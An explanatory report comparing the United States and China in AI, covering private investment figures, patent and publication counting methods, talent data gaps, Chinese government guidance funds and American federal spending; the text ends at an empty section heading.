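# The United States and China in AI: where investment, talent and research are concentrated

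## How a country's share of AI is measured

The United States and China are the two largest centres of artificial intelligence (AI) research and business. Together they received about 87% of the world's private investment in AI companies in 2025 and accounted for about 86% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. Comparisons between them usually rely on a few yearly figures for money, people, papers, patents and AI models. Many of those figures, including the two above, come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of a statistical report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

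US companies received 23 times as much private AI investment as Chinese companies in 2025, while China had 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States had 12%. Each figure on its own would suggest that a different country is far ahead. The two figures measure different stages of the work in different years, and they use different rules for assigning investment and patents to countries.

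### Inputs and outputs, stocks and flows

Money and people are inputs to AI, while papers, patents and models are outputs, which can trail the inputs by years. Patent offices take time to examine applications, so the patents of 2024 grew out of research from earlier years, when the funding gap was much narrower. From 2013 to 2024, US companies raised about four times as much private money as Chinese companies, according to Stanford HAI's totals. The far larger American sums of 2025 will show up in patents late, if at all, because a company can spend its money on computing and produce a model without filing a patent application.

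People are harder to count than money because nobody keeps a register of AI researchers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang call talent "a quantifiable input" in Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), but studies usually count researchers through their work, for instance by listing everyone with a paper at a selective conference. The result depends partly on who publishes. If a company stops its researchers from publishing, they disappear from the talent figures as well as the publication figures, even though they still work there.

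A second distinction is between stocks, which are what a country holds at one moment, and flows, which are what it gains or loses over a period. Zeki, a company that sells data on skilled workers, counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in India, the next country on its list. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI reports that the yearly inflow from abroad was 89% smaller in 2025 than in 2017. A population built up over decades can still hold steady, or even grow, on a small intake from abroad because universities at home also add to it.

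The 23-to-1 ratio of US to Chinese investment measures a flow over a single year. From 2013 to 2025, US companies raised $757.3 billion and Chinese companies $131.8 billion, a ratio of a little under six to one. US companies raised more than a third of their total in 2025. Even these cumulative totals only roughly measure a stock, because companies spend what they raise.

### Why comparisons start in 2017

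Many comparisons start in 2017, partly because the AI Index began that year, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), but mainly because China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan made AI a national strategy and set target dates for it, in three steps according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

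| By | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

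*China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, put China's 2025 target for its core AI industry at $59 billion of output a year.

China's numerical targets are for the size of its AI industry, not its share of the world's papers, patents, researchers or investment, so the usual international measures cannot show whether China met them. Its 2030 aim comes closest to a comparison with other countries, but it does not specify a unit of measurement.

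In its 2017 AI plan, the Chinese government ranked the country second in the world for the number of scientific papers and patents. But it also listed what China lacked, including major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and described cutting-edge talent as "far from meeting demand".

The American share of AI patents peaked in 2015, two years before the 2017 plan, and had been falling since. A chart that starts in 2017 can therefore make the plan look like the cause of the decline.

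### Which country a thing belongs to

A company usually counts towards the country where it has its headquarters. Investment counts towards the country of the company that receives it, whatever the investor's nationality. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of March 2025 therefore adds to the American total, although the Japanese group SoftBank led it. That round was more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised that year. The American total measures what American companies received, though Lynch writes of America "outspending" other countries. If a start-up founded in Beijing moves its headquarters to Singapore, its later funding rounds no longer count towards China's total, even though the same engineers may be doing the same work.

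A country's share of AI researchers can be counted in at least three ways. MacroPolo (2019), the research arm of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, sorted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by country of origin, country of graduate school and the place where they worked or studied at the time. Someone who earned a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate in California and now works for Google near San Francisco counts as Chinese by origin and American by the other two measures. Later studies generally use the country of the undergraduate degree as a stand-in for origin, since conference papers do not give an author's nationality.

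Whether researchers are counted by workplace or by origin matters because so many move between China and the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2025), which traced 675 authors from the 2019 conference, notes earlier findings that researchers from China contribute at least as much to American AI output as researchers from the United States. Counting the researchers from China by workplace credits the United States with their papers, while counting them by origin credits China with their training. Counts by origin are more useful to a government worried about losing its graduates, and counts by workplace to a company looking for staff.

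Databases assign a paper to the countries of the institutions its authors name. When the paper gives no institution, a database may infer one from the author's recent publications. Stanford HAI places the organisations behind the most-cited papers by their headquarters, so a paper on that list from Microsoft's large research laboratory in Beijing counts as American.

For patents, Stanford HAI groups all the filings for one invention into a single family and assigns it to the country whose patent office granted it first, regardless of the inventor's address. An American company's invention counts as Chinese if it is first patented in China, and a Chinese company's invention counts as American if it is first patented in the United States. China's 74% is therefore the share of inventions first patented in China, which is slightly different from the share that Chinese inventors produced.

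### Whole and fractional counting

Papers often have authors in several countries, and there are two common ways to assign credit for them. Whole counting gives one full credit to every country where at least one author works. Fractional counting splits a single credit equally among the authors, and each country gets the shares of the authors who work there. If two authors of a paper work in the United States and one works in China, whole counting gives each country 1, while fractional counting gives the United States 2/3 and China 1/3.

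Fractional counting divides one credit per paper among the countries involved, so the credits always add up to the number of papers. Whole counting gives each of those countries a full credit, so the total is higher, and the excess grows with international collaboration. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, and the ten leading countries and regions hold 155 credits in its list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. Of those papers, 46 had at least one author at an American institution and 41 had at least one at a Chinese institution, and some are counted for both countries.

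The counting method can change a ranking. A country that supplies one of the ten authors on each of three papers gets 3 credits under whole counting and 0.3 under fractional counting. A country that writes two papers alone gets 2 under either method, so it trails the first country under whole counting but leads it under fractional counting. Whole counting is better for measuring how many papers a country took part in, and fractional counting is better for measuring how much of the work it did.

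Joint work also complicates counts of AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of notable models, links a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a model with authors in both the United States and China counts once for each country.

Many datasets list Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, mainland China has 41, Hong Kong has 15 and the United States has 46. Adding the mainland and Hong Kong figures would count joint papers twice, so their combined total is somewhere between 41 and 56. Depending on the overlap, the mainland and Hong Kong together could have fewer of these papers than the United States or more.

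### The main data sources and their gaps

Seven sources supply most of the figures in common use.

| Source | What it holds | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Quid | Funding rounds of AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013 | Covers private funding; leaves out state funds |
| LinkedIn | Jobs, skills and locations that members enter on their own profiles | No country figures; Hong Kong has its own |
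| Zeki | People in 21 countries with a record of contributing to AI research, datasets or models | No figures |
| OpenAlex | An open catalogue of scholarly papers and their authors' institutions | Covers it, though the AI Index counts only papers in English |
| PATSTAT Global | The European Patent Office's worldwide patent database | Covers it |
| NeurIPS author lists | Authors of papers accepted at the conference | Covers researchers who publish there |
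| Epoch AI | A hand-picked list of notable models | Covers it, subject to the compilers' judgement |

The worst gap is in the data on talent, where two sources leave out workers in mainland China. According to *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI website, LinkedIn normally includes a country only if its members cover at least 40% of the labour force and the country has at least 10 AI hires in any month. LinkedIn includes India, which falls short of 40%, because of its weight in the world economy, but has made no such exception for mainland China. *Talent in talent out*, a study of more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals by the think tank interface, also omits China's domestic workforce for lack of data.

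Stanford HAI states that the United States is home to more AI talent than any other country, and Lynch adds "by far". Both statements are based on Zeki's data, which exclude people in China. The claim is true among the 21 countries on Zeki's list, but the data can't show whether the United States has more AI talent than China. A study that did count researchers in China, summarised in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, found more of the top researchers there than in the United States in 2025.

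Publication data cover China better, but many papers have no country recorded. In 2024 the OpenAlex catalogue had no country for 39.3% of AI publications, more than the shares of China (17.8%) and the United States (7.3%) combined. The share with no country had risen sharply from the year before, and Stanford HAI thinks changes in the catalogue's records probably caused the rise.

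## Private investment in AI companies

Investors put $344.7 billion into privately held AI companies in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. American companies received $285.9 billion of it, or 83%, and Chinese companies received $12.4 billion, or 3.6%. Stanford HAI takes these figures from Quid, a data company. The 23-to-1 ratio between the two countries depends partly on what Quid counts as an AI company and as an investment.

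### What Quid counts

Quid indexes more than eight million company profiles. Its records of companies and deals come from Capital IQ, a financial database, and Crunchbase supplies missing data, especially for young companies. Quid identifies AI companies by searching business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". Stanford HAI then drops companies that have raised less than $1.5 million since 2013, according to the main text of its report, or since 2015, according to the appendix.

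Private investment here means private financing rounds, such as venture capital and private equity. Quid defines a private placement as a sale of new shares or new debt to one or more chosen investors, so a company that borrows this way can add to the total without giving up ownership.

Stanford HAI also publishes a larger figure, total corporate investment, which reached $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025. It includes private investment, mergers and acquisitions ($214.4 billion), and minority stakes and share sales on stock markets (about $23 billion together). Private investment is the better guide to what AI companies have to spend, because most of the additional money is paid to the previous owners of acquired companies.

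The series still misses some of the most important developers. It excludes publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending, according to Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026), so it leaves out the AI work of Google and Alibaba. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store in January 2025, raised no outside money until June 2026, so it added nothing to China's total for 2025.

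Quid's investment totals also leave out deals of undisclosed size. Quid recorded 5,505 private deals in 2025, with an average size of $66.5 million, and multiplying the two gives the world total only if one excludes the 324 deals of undisclosed size. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, instead estimates a value for every undisclosed deal, typically around 40% of the total, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). CSET also counts mergers and acquisitions and excludes debt. If Chinese companies leave deal sizes undisclosed more often than American ones do, Quid understates China's total, but its published figures do not break undisclosed deals down by country.

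### The gap in 2025

Quid counted 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2025 and 161 in China, which had slightly fewer than the United Kingdom's 172. The United States had about 12 times as many as China, and its lead in money invested was about twice as large. Very roughly, then, American companies raised about twice as much each as Chinese ones.

The difference is largest in generative AI, which produces text, images or code. American generative AI companies raised $163.6 billion and Chinese ones raised $1.5 billion. Generative AI made up 57% of the American total and 12% of the Chinese one. Excluding it, American companies still raised about 11 times as much as Chinese companies.

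The generative AI figures are the least certain of the set because they depend on how a database labels companies. The *AI Index* finds these companies by searching for phrases such as "generative AI", and its world total for 2025 is $170.9 billion. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses the database of the British firm Preqin, gives a total of $35.3 billion. The OECD places model developers such as Anthropic and xAI in the broad category of IT infrastructure and hosting, which received $109.3 billion.

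Preqin's data, which cover only venture capital, put 2025 investment at $194 billion for American AI companies and $13.9 billion for Chinese ones. That is a ratio of 14 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 in Quid's data. Preqin's American figure is about a third lower than Quid's, and its Chinese figure is slightly higher.

Both ratios cover a single year. Quid's ratio for 2013 to 2025 as a whole is only 5.7 to 1, so most of the gap is recent.

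### From 2017 to the parting of the lines

Of the $15.2 billion that AI start-ups raised worldwide in 2017, Chinese companies took 48% and American companies 38%, according to a count by the research firm CB Insights described in MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year*. China's share was 11.3% in 2016, according to Ouyang's *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms* (2018). These figures imply that Chinese funding rose from about $0.7 billion to $7.3 billion in one year.

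ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* (2018) also put China first, with $5 billion to America's $4.4 billion. The amounts are less certain than the ranking, since Synced's *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* (2018) gives CB Insights' own world total as $12.5 billion, with the same shares.

China overtook the United States in AI investment in 2017 because of a few very large rounds. Chinese companies made only 9% of that year's deals and American companies made half, according to Machine Learning Times, so the average Chinese deal was about seven times as large as the average American one. The United States also had 1.82 times as many AI companies as China, according to a count by the start-up database IT Juzi and Tencent News in the World Economic Forum's *China or America* (2017). By 2018 the United States was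 back in first place, according to ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets a Reality Check*.

The table compares the 2017 counts with later ones. The 2024 figures and the yearly averages are calculated from the totals and growth rates that Stanford HAI published in 2026.

| Period | Count | United States ($bn) | China ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CB Insights | 5.8 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
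| 2017 | ABI Research | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 2013–23, yearly average | Quid | 32.9 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 2024 | Quid | 109.9 | 9.4 | 12 |
| 2025 | Quid | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| 2025 | Preqin, via OECD | 194.0 | 13.9 | 14 |

Private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2025 was about a quarter above its annual average for 2013 to 2023, while investment in American AI companies was almost nine times its average for the same period.

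Earlier editions of the *AI Index* put the ratio of American to Chinese private AI investment at about 3 to 1 in 2021, 3.5 to 1 in 2022 and almost 9 to 1 in 2023. In 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chinese companies' funding fell by more than 40% while American companies' funding rose by about a fifth.

Quid revises its figures for past years as it finds old deals. Voronoi's *The US Leads the World in Artificial Intelligence Startups* gives totals for 2013 to 2023 of $335 billion for the United States and $104 billion for China, which match an earlier edition. The 2026 edition implies about $361 billion and $110 billion. Revisions of that size would not change the date.

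The databases differ more on the boom as a whole. In Quid's data, world private investment in AI was $145.4 billion in 2021, fell to $104.3 billion in 2023 and then more than tripled. In Preqin's data, it was $257.3 billion in 2021 and returned to about that level in 2025, at $258.7 billion.

### Why the gap widened

In 2023, Chinese funding dropped while American funding grew. In 2025 both grew, Chinese funding by 32% and American funding by 160%. Troubles in China can help explain the 2023 divergence, and they may explain why China did not have a boom of its own, but they cannot explain why American companies raised almost nine times their earlier average.

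Regulation in China may have reduced investment in AI companies after a delay, but these totals can't show by how much. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company. They later fined the online retailer Alibaba, and in July 2021 they opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. Venture investors earn their return when a start-up lists or is sold, so a threat to listings discourages investment. The timing fits only loosely, however. The ratio of US to Chinese investment was still about 3 to 1 in 2021, and Chinese investment fell during a slump that, according to the OECD, halved AI venture funding worldwide between 2021 and 2023.

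According to the OECD, AI's share of all venture capital in China has stayed fairly flat, largely because investors there put more into other fields, including energy, raw materials and mobility. This suggests that investors' choices, as well as a shortage of money, limit AI investment there.

**The retreat of dollar funds.** Foreign institutions, many of them American, financed much of China's start-up boom of the 2010s through venture funds raised in US dollars. Some of the firms that ran these funds later separated their Chinese and American businesses. Sequoia Capital, one of the best known, announced its split in 2023. China lost foreign funding, but Chinese investors still had money to invest. According to the OECD, they put $17.2 billion into AI companies around the world in 2025, more than the $13.9 billion that Chinese AI companies received from all investors. The comparison is approximate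 because the investor's country is not identified for about $36 billion of that year's AI investment.

President Joe Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies in August 2023, and the US Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule bars Americans from taking certain stakes in Chinese companies whose AI systems are for military or mass-surveillance use or were trained with more than a set amount of computing. For some less sensitive deals, investors only have to notify the Treasury. The rule initially exempted publicly traded shares. Congress wrote similar limits into law in December 2025.

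The timing suggests that the rule is not the main cause. American companies were already raising 12 times as much as Chinese ones in 2024, before the rule applied, and Chinese funding rose by a third in the rule's first year. Investors may well have held back from 2023 on, once they knew that limits were coming. But even the largest plausible effect of the rule is small compared with the $176 billion increase in American funding in 2025.

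Very large rounds account for a good part of the gap between American and Chinese investment, but a wide gap remains without them. Quid recorded 28 private deals above $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 in 2024. The largest was OpenAI's $40 billion round, which made up 14% of the American total. Without it, American companies would still have received about 20 times as much as Chinese companies. In the OECD's count, the five largest AI venture deals of the year came to nearly $63 billion. Even if all five went to American companies, the remaining American deals would total $131 billion, more than nine times what Chinese companies received.

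American investment is also concentrated geographically. Companies in California raised $218 billion, over 75% of the national total and almost 18 times as much as all Chinese companies. Companies in Colorado ($19 billion) and New York ($13 billion) also each raised more than China's. More than half of the states received less than $100 million each. The comparison between the two countries is largely between China and the San Francisco Bay Area, though Quid's figures by state are incomplete.

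Investors had a commercial reason to favour the American companies. Around the beginning of 2026, OpenAI's annual revenue was running at about $25 billion and Anthropic's at about $19 billion, according to Epoch AI estimates reproduced by Stanford HAI. In the same estimates, the figure for Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, is $53 million. The estimates are rough because they rest on company statements and press reports, but a gap of several hundredfold is unlikely to be explained by error.

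### Funding rounds and listings in 2026

Stanford HAI has not yet published Quid's figures for 2026, and most other sources count start-ups in every field. Start-ups worldwide raised $679 billion in the first nine months, according to Crunchbase, and American companies raised about $515.8 billion, according to a separate report by PitchBook and the US venture capital association. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business-news site, compares the two figures, which imply an American share of about three quarters, though the two databases count differently. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives a slightly higher world total of $698.3 billion, double that of a year earlier. AI companies received almost two thirds of venture funding in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026),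 which uses Crunchbase data.

Two funding rounds were far larger than the rest. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round at the end of March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion on 28 May at a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI's round was almost ten times what all Chinese AI companies raised in 2025. Huxiu reports that the two companies together received 43% of the world's venture funding in the first half of the year. The third quarter had no round as large as these two, but it had a record 27 rounds of $1 billion or more, including $5 billion each for Databricks and Safe Superintelligence.

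Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers, so part of the funding comes back to them as sales. Corporate venture investors accounted for 87.9% of the value of American AI venture deals, according to Huxiu. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, made more than $40 billion of AI equity investments in the first four months of 2026, and cloud companies tie their investments to long contracts for computing. Investment from a supplier is a weaker sign of outside confidence than money from a pension fund, and the same money may appear again in figures for suppliers' capital spending.

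DeepSeek raised China's two largest rounds of the year. In June it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*), which made it China's most valuable AI start-up. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, provided a controlling share of the money, and the other top backers were the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*).

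In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more. The investors included Chinese technology groups and some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. On 20 November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that company records list the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, along with Tencent, CATL and several venture firms. The mix of private and state investors makes the round hard to classify in a measure of private investment.

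DeepSeek's two rounds total about $23 billion, nearly double what all AI companies in China raised in 2025. If Quid counts both rounds in full, the ratio of American to Chinese investment for 2026 will probably be lower than 23 to 1. As a crude estimate, the ratio would be about 14 to 1 if all other Chinese companies together repeat the 2025 total and American AI companies raise $500 billion. As in 2017, one company's fundraising would have changed China's total substantially.

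Other Chinese developers have turned to the stock market. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised $558 million, and its rival MiniMax followed a day later with $619 million, according to an AFP report carried by Space Daily (2026). MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 78% on their first day of trading. Zhipu, MiniMax and two Chinese chipmakers, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, together raised HK$17.7 billion ($2.3 billion) in the first two weeks of the year, as Caixin Global's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026) reported.

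Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million yuan, and paid 1.15 billion yuan in computing fees alone, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). At that pace, the proceeds of its listing would cover less than a year of losses. Zhipu had first prepared to list in Shanghai but switched to Hong Kong in December 2025, after getting no response from China's securities regulator. By June 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax were also preparing for mainland listings, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

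Chinese developers disagree about whether to raise money by listing. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, argued in an internal letter on 31 December 2025 that private markets were still more efficient for AI start-ups. The largest American developers also relied on private markets for most of 2026. In October Huxiu reported that OpenAI had postponed its listing until 2027 and that Anthropic was aiming to list at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

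The private investment figure excludes money that a company raises by listing, which counts toward total corporate investment, and any later share sales by the listed company. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong while their American rivals, with far more revenue, were still raising tens of billions of dollars privately. The Hong Kong sums are too small to change the ratio between the two countries much, but if more Chinese developers list early, the private figure will cover a shrinking share of what they raise.

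## State funds and capital spending by large companies

Quid's count of private investment leaves out two large sources of funding. Chinese governments buy stakes in companies through state funds, and large technology companies in both countries build data centres with profits and borrowed money. Counting the state funds narrows the American lead in funding, and nearly closes it for the years before 2024. Company spending on data centres heavily favours the United States.

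### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund is a Chinese state investment fund meant both to earn a return and to serve official priorities, such as building up the chip industry or bringing employers to a particular city. According to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a CSET study of hundreds of Chinese-language documents, a ministry, province or city usually creates the fund, announces a target size and pays in part of the money from its own budget. It then looks for other investors, whose money Chinese officials call "social capital". Most funds aim to raise 70 to 80% of their total this way.

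Many of the outside investors in China's government-sponsored funds are state-owned companies and state-run banks rather than private firms. To attract them, the government sponsor may give up some of its income from the fund or agree to bear their losses.

Most guidance funds are limited partnerships. A general partner makes the investments and runs the fund day to day, while limited partners supply capital and share the gains or losses. The general partner can be a body the government created for the purpose, a state-owned investment company or an outside professional firm. Officials and government-appointed expert committees also influence decisions, more in some funds than in others. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes tighter state control, in which a government agency is the general partner, holds a veto and supplies most of the capital.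 There are well over a thousand funds, so each description probably fits some of them.

Many guidance funds must invest in their home province or city, in a named industry, or in companies at a certain stage of growth. A fund can buy into companies directly or put money into other funds ("sub-funds") that choose the companies. Sometimes a fund is set up to support a particular company. The city of Weifang, in Shandong province, built a fund around a local gearbox maker that had developed a new product but could not afford to mass-produce it. The fund provided 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million yuan in debt, so guidance fund money is not always venture capital in the usual sense.

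A fund's announced size is a poor guide to what companies receive. By early 2020 Chinese officials had set up 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of the target, and Luong and colleagues found that much of that money never went into any project. The amount raised is also uncertain. The research firms Zero2IPO and ChinaVenture put the total for June 2019 at 4 trillion and 2 trillion yuan respectively, according to The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*.

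Zero2IPO also supplied the totals in the CSET study and most of the data in *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, so agreement between studies of these funds is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used independent data.

### The $184 billion estimate

Beraja and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to trace government fund money to individual companies. They took lists of government funds from Zero2IPO and CVSource, another investment database, and looked up each fund in Tianyancha, which holds the registration records of more than 80 million Chinese firms, including their shareholders. When a government fund held shares in another fund, they looked up what that fund owned, and so on through four layers, stopping whenever they reached a company that makes goods or sells services. Intermediate funds handled 73% of the money, and tracing four layers let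 them link more than 90% of the total to companies.

The data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies. Investment totaled $912 billion by mid-2023, of which $184 billion went to 9,623 AI companies in more than 20,000 transactions, an average of about $19 million per company.

The $184 billion total is more reliable than the $912 billion. Beraja and colleagues describe the $912 billion in one place as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital, and a guidance fund can hold capital for years without investing it. The dates are also unclear. The dataset starts in 2000, but the paper's introduction assigns the whole $912 billion to the decade before mid-2023, as does *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Investment in AI companies grew steadily from 2015, so most of the $184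 billion is probably recent.

Beraja and colleagues define AI companies broadly. They searched the business descriptions in firms' registration records for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million AI firms. Quid's much shorter list of search terms would miss many of these, so a factory-automation supplier in an inland province could count as an AI company in the Chinese state figure but not in the private one.

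### Which companies the state backs

Government funds chose AI companies with weaker records than those private funds chose. Beraja and colleagues measured a company's record by the number of software products it had made before its first investment. Companies backed by government funds had made about one more product than similar firms that no fund backed, and companies backed by private funds had made about three more.

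By the end of 2023, software production had grown faster in percentage terms at state-backed companies than at privately backed ones. After adjusting for company age and earlier output, it grew about 510 percentage points more at companies with government money than at unfunded companies, and about 380 points more at companies with private money. Privately backed companies still made more software in total, and fast percentage growth is easier from a low base. A count of software products also does not measure their quality or sales.

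Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread roughly in line with where AI companies are, but tilt somewhat towards poorer provinces.

Of the AI companies that received money from both government and private funds, about 71% got the government money first. Private investment was 21 percentage points more likely to follow a direct purchase by a government fund from the company's home area than an indirect purchase by one from elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues interpret a direct purchase as a signal to private investors that officials favour the company. The data would also fit if local officials know which companies are about to do well, or if private investors value the political connection. Beraja and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the returns justify the money.

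*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (2026), which covers all industries, finds that government funds prefer more mature companies with larger registered capital. Luong and colleagues likewise concluded that guidance funds often fail to back young companies as intended. These results are compatible with the findings above because an old, well-capitalised company can still have written little software, especially in manufacturing, where government funds are more concentrated than private ones.

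### Testing the 23-to-1 ratio

Stanford HAI warns that private investment figures alone probably understate how much capital China directs to AI, and cites the $184 billion. How much that sum changes the comparison depends on which years one assigns it to.

| Treatment of the $184 billion | Years compared | United States ($bn) | China ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
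| Spread evenly over 24 years | 2025 | 285.9 | 20.1 | 14 |
| Spread over 2015 to mid-2023 | 2025 | 285.9 | 34.1 | 8.4 |
| All assigned to 2025 | 2025 | 285.9 | 196.4 | 1.5 |
| Left out | 2013–23 | 361 | 110 | 3.3 |
| Counted in full | 2013–23 | 361 | 294 | 1.2 |

Spreading the total evenly adds $7.7 billion a year, which is too low for recent years because these funds' AI investment grew rapidly only after 2015. Assigning the whole total to 2025 is unrealistic but gives an upper limit. Even if Chinese state funds had made 23 years of AI investments in that one year, American companies would still have received about one and a half times as much as Chinese companies. To close the gap, the funds would have had to invest $273 billion in 2025.

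The comparison for 2013 to 2023 is more informative because both sides spent the money in roughly the same years. Over that period, the American lead almost disappears. Quid's figures in 2023 showed a lead of more than three to one but left out most of the Chinese money. The large gap in 2025 comes from an American boom that Chinese state funds are too small to offset.

These calculations assume that none of the state money is already in Quid's Chinese total, but some probably is, since government and private funds often back the same companies, sometimes in the same round. They also use the wide definition of an AI company. Both assumptions raise China's figure. However, the totals count only guidance funds and leave out other state support, such as subsidies, cheap land and loans from state banks, which lowers it.

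The test also assumes that state spending has continued at the old pace since mid-2023. The average number of new funds fell from 238 a year in 2013 to 2018 to 115 a year from 2019, but the state has since turned back to AI. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes commitments of hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over eighteen months, along with new national AI funds. Even 500 billion yuan, if the funds spent all of it, would be about $70 billion, or a quarter of what American companies raised privately in 2025 alone.

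### China's national venture fund

In March 2025 China announced a state venture capital fund of 1 trillion yuan, or $138 billion, for AI and other advanced technologies. The central government is contributing 100 billion yuan, which is the $14 billion in the title of Caixin Global's *China launches $14 billion state fund to back strategic tech industries* (2025). It aims to raise the rest from local governments, state companies, banks and private investors.

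The fund formally started on 26 December 2025, nearly ten months after the announcement. It has three tiers: a national fund company, three regional funds (for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou) and more than 600 planned sub-funds. Officials say they will choose professional managers by competition and, unlike many older guidance funds, will not require them to invest in a particular place. The fund will run for 20 years, and at least 70% of its capital is for seed and early-stage companies, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025).

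Caixin Global reports that the fund gives priority to companies worth less than 500 million yuan (about $70 million) and invests at most 50 million yuan at a time. It will therefore not finance China's leading model developers. DeepSeek's valuation in June 2026, for example, was about 700 times the 500 million yuan threshold. Spending the central government's money alone would take 2,000 investments of 50 million yuan each.

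Spending has started slowly. By March 2026 the Beijing-area fund had agreed to invest in four sub-funds and one company and had made its first payments (GMT8 Press, *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds*, 2026). By July all three regional funds existed, each with more than 50 billion yuan, and nine more fund managers had signed letters of intent with the Beijing-area fund (National Business Daily, *一周产业基金*, 2026). If the regional funds together hold a little over 150 billion yuan, investors in the sub-funds still have to supply most of the trillion.

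On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that helped set up the fund, repeated that the fund would focus on young companies in "future industries". The Cailian Press report on the briefing includes no figure for money spent.

### American public spending

The US government has mostly supported AI by paying for research and buying products. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in such spending from 2013 to 2024: $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $650 million in "other transaction agreements", a more flexible kind of contract. Annual spending rose from less than $0.3 billion in 2017 to $5.9 billion in 2024. Most grant money comes from the health department and the National Science Foundation. The Defense Department accounted for 74% of contract spending in 2024.

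The $184 billion from Chinese guidance funds is nine times the American figure, but the two sums pay for different things. A grant to a university laboratory brings the government no shares, while a guidance fund owns part of a company and may get its money back. Guidance fund capital also includes money from state companies and banks. Chinese research spending is more comparable to the American figure. Beraja and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $10 billion for 2018, compared with about half a billion in the American count for that year. They put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year.

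The American count is narrow. Stanford HAI includes an award only from the point at which AI first appears in it, and the federal procurement database omits classified contracts. The count also excludes the $39 billion that Congress set aside in 2022 for chip factories, although chips and electronics are among the largest fields for Chinese government funds.

Federal support has also changed since 2024. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) argues that the Trump administration is running large government projects in AI while it deregulates the industry. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to lead the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The government has also made it easier to get permits for data centres, which can be worth a great deal to a company but does not appear in any spending total. Even doubling the 2024 figure would add only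 about 4% to American private investment in 2025.

### Capital expenditure

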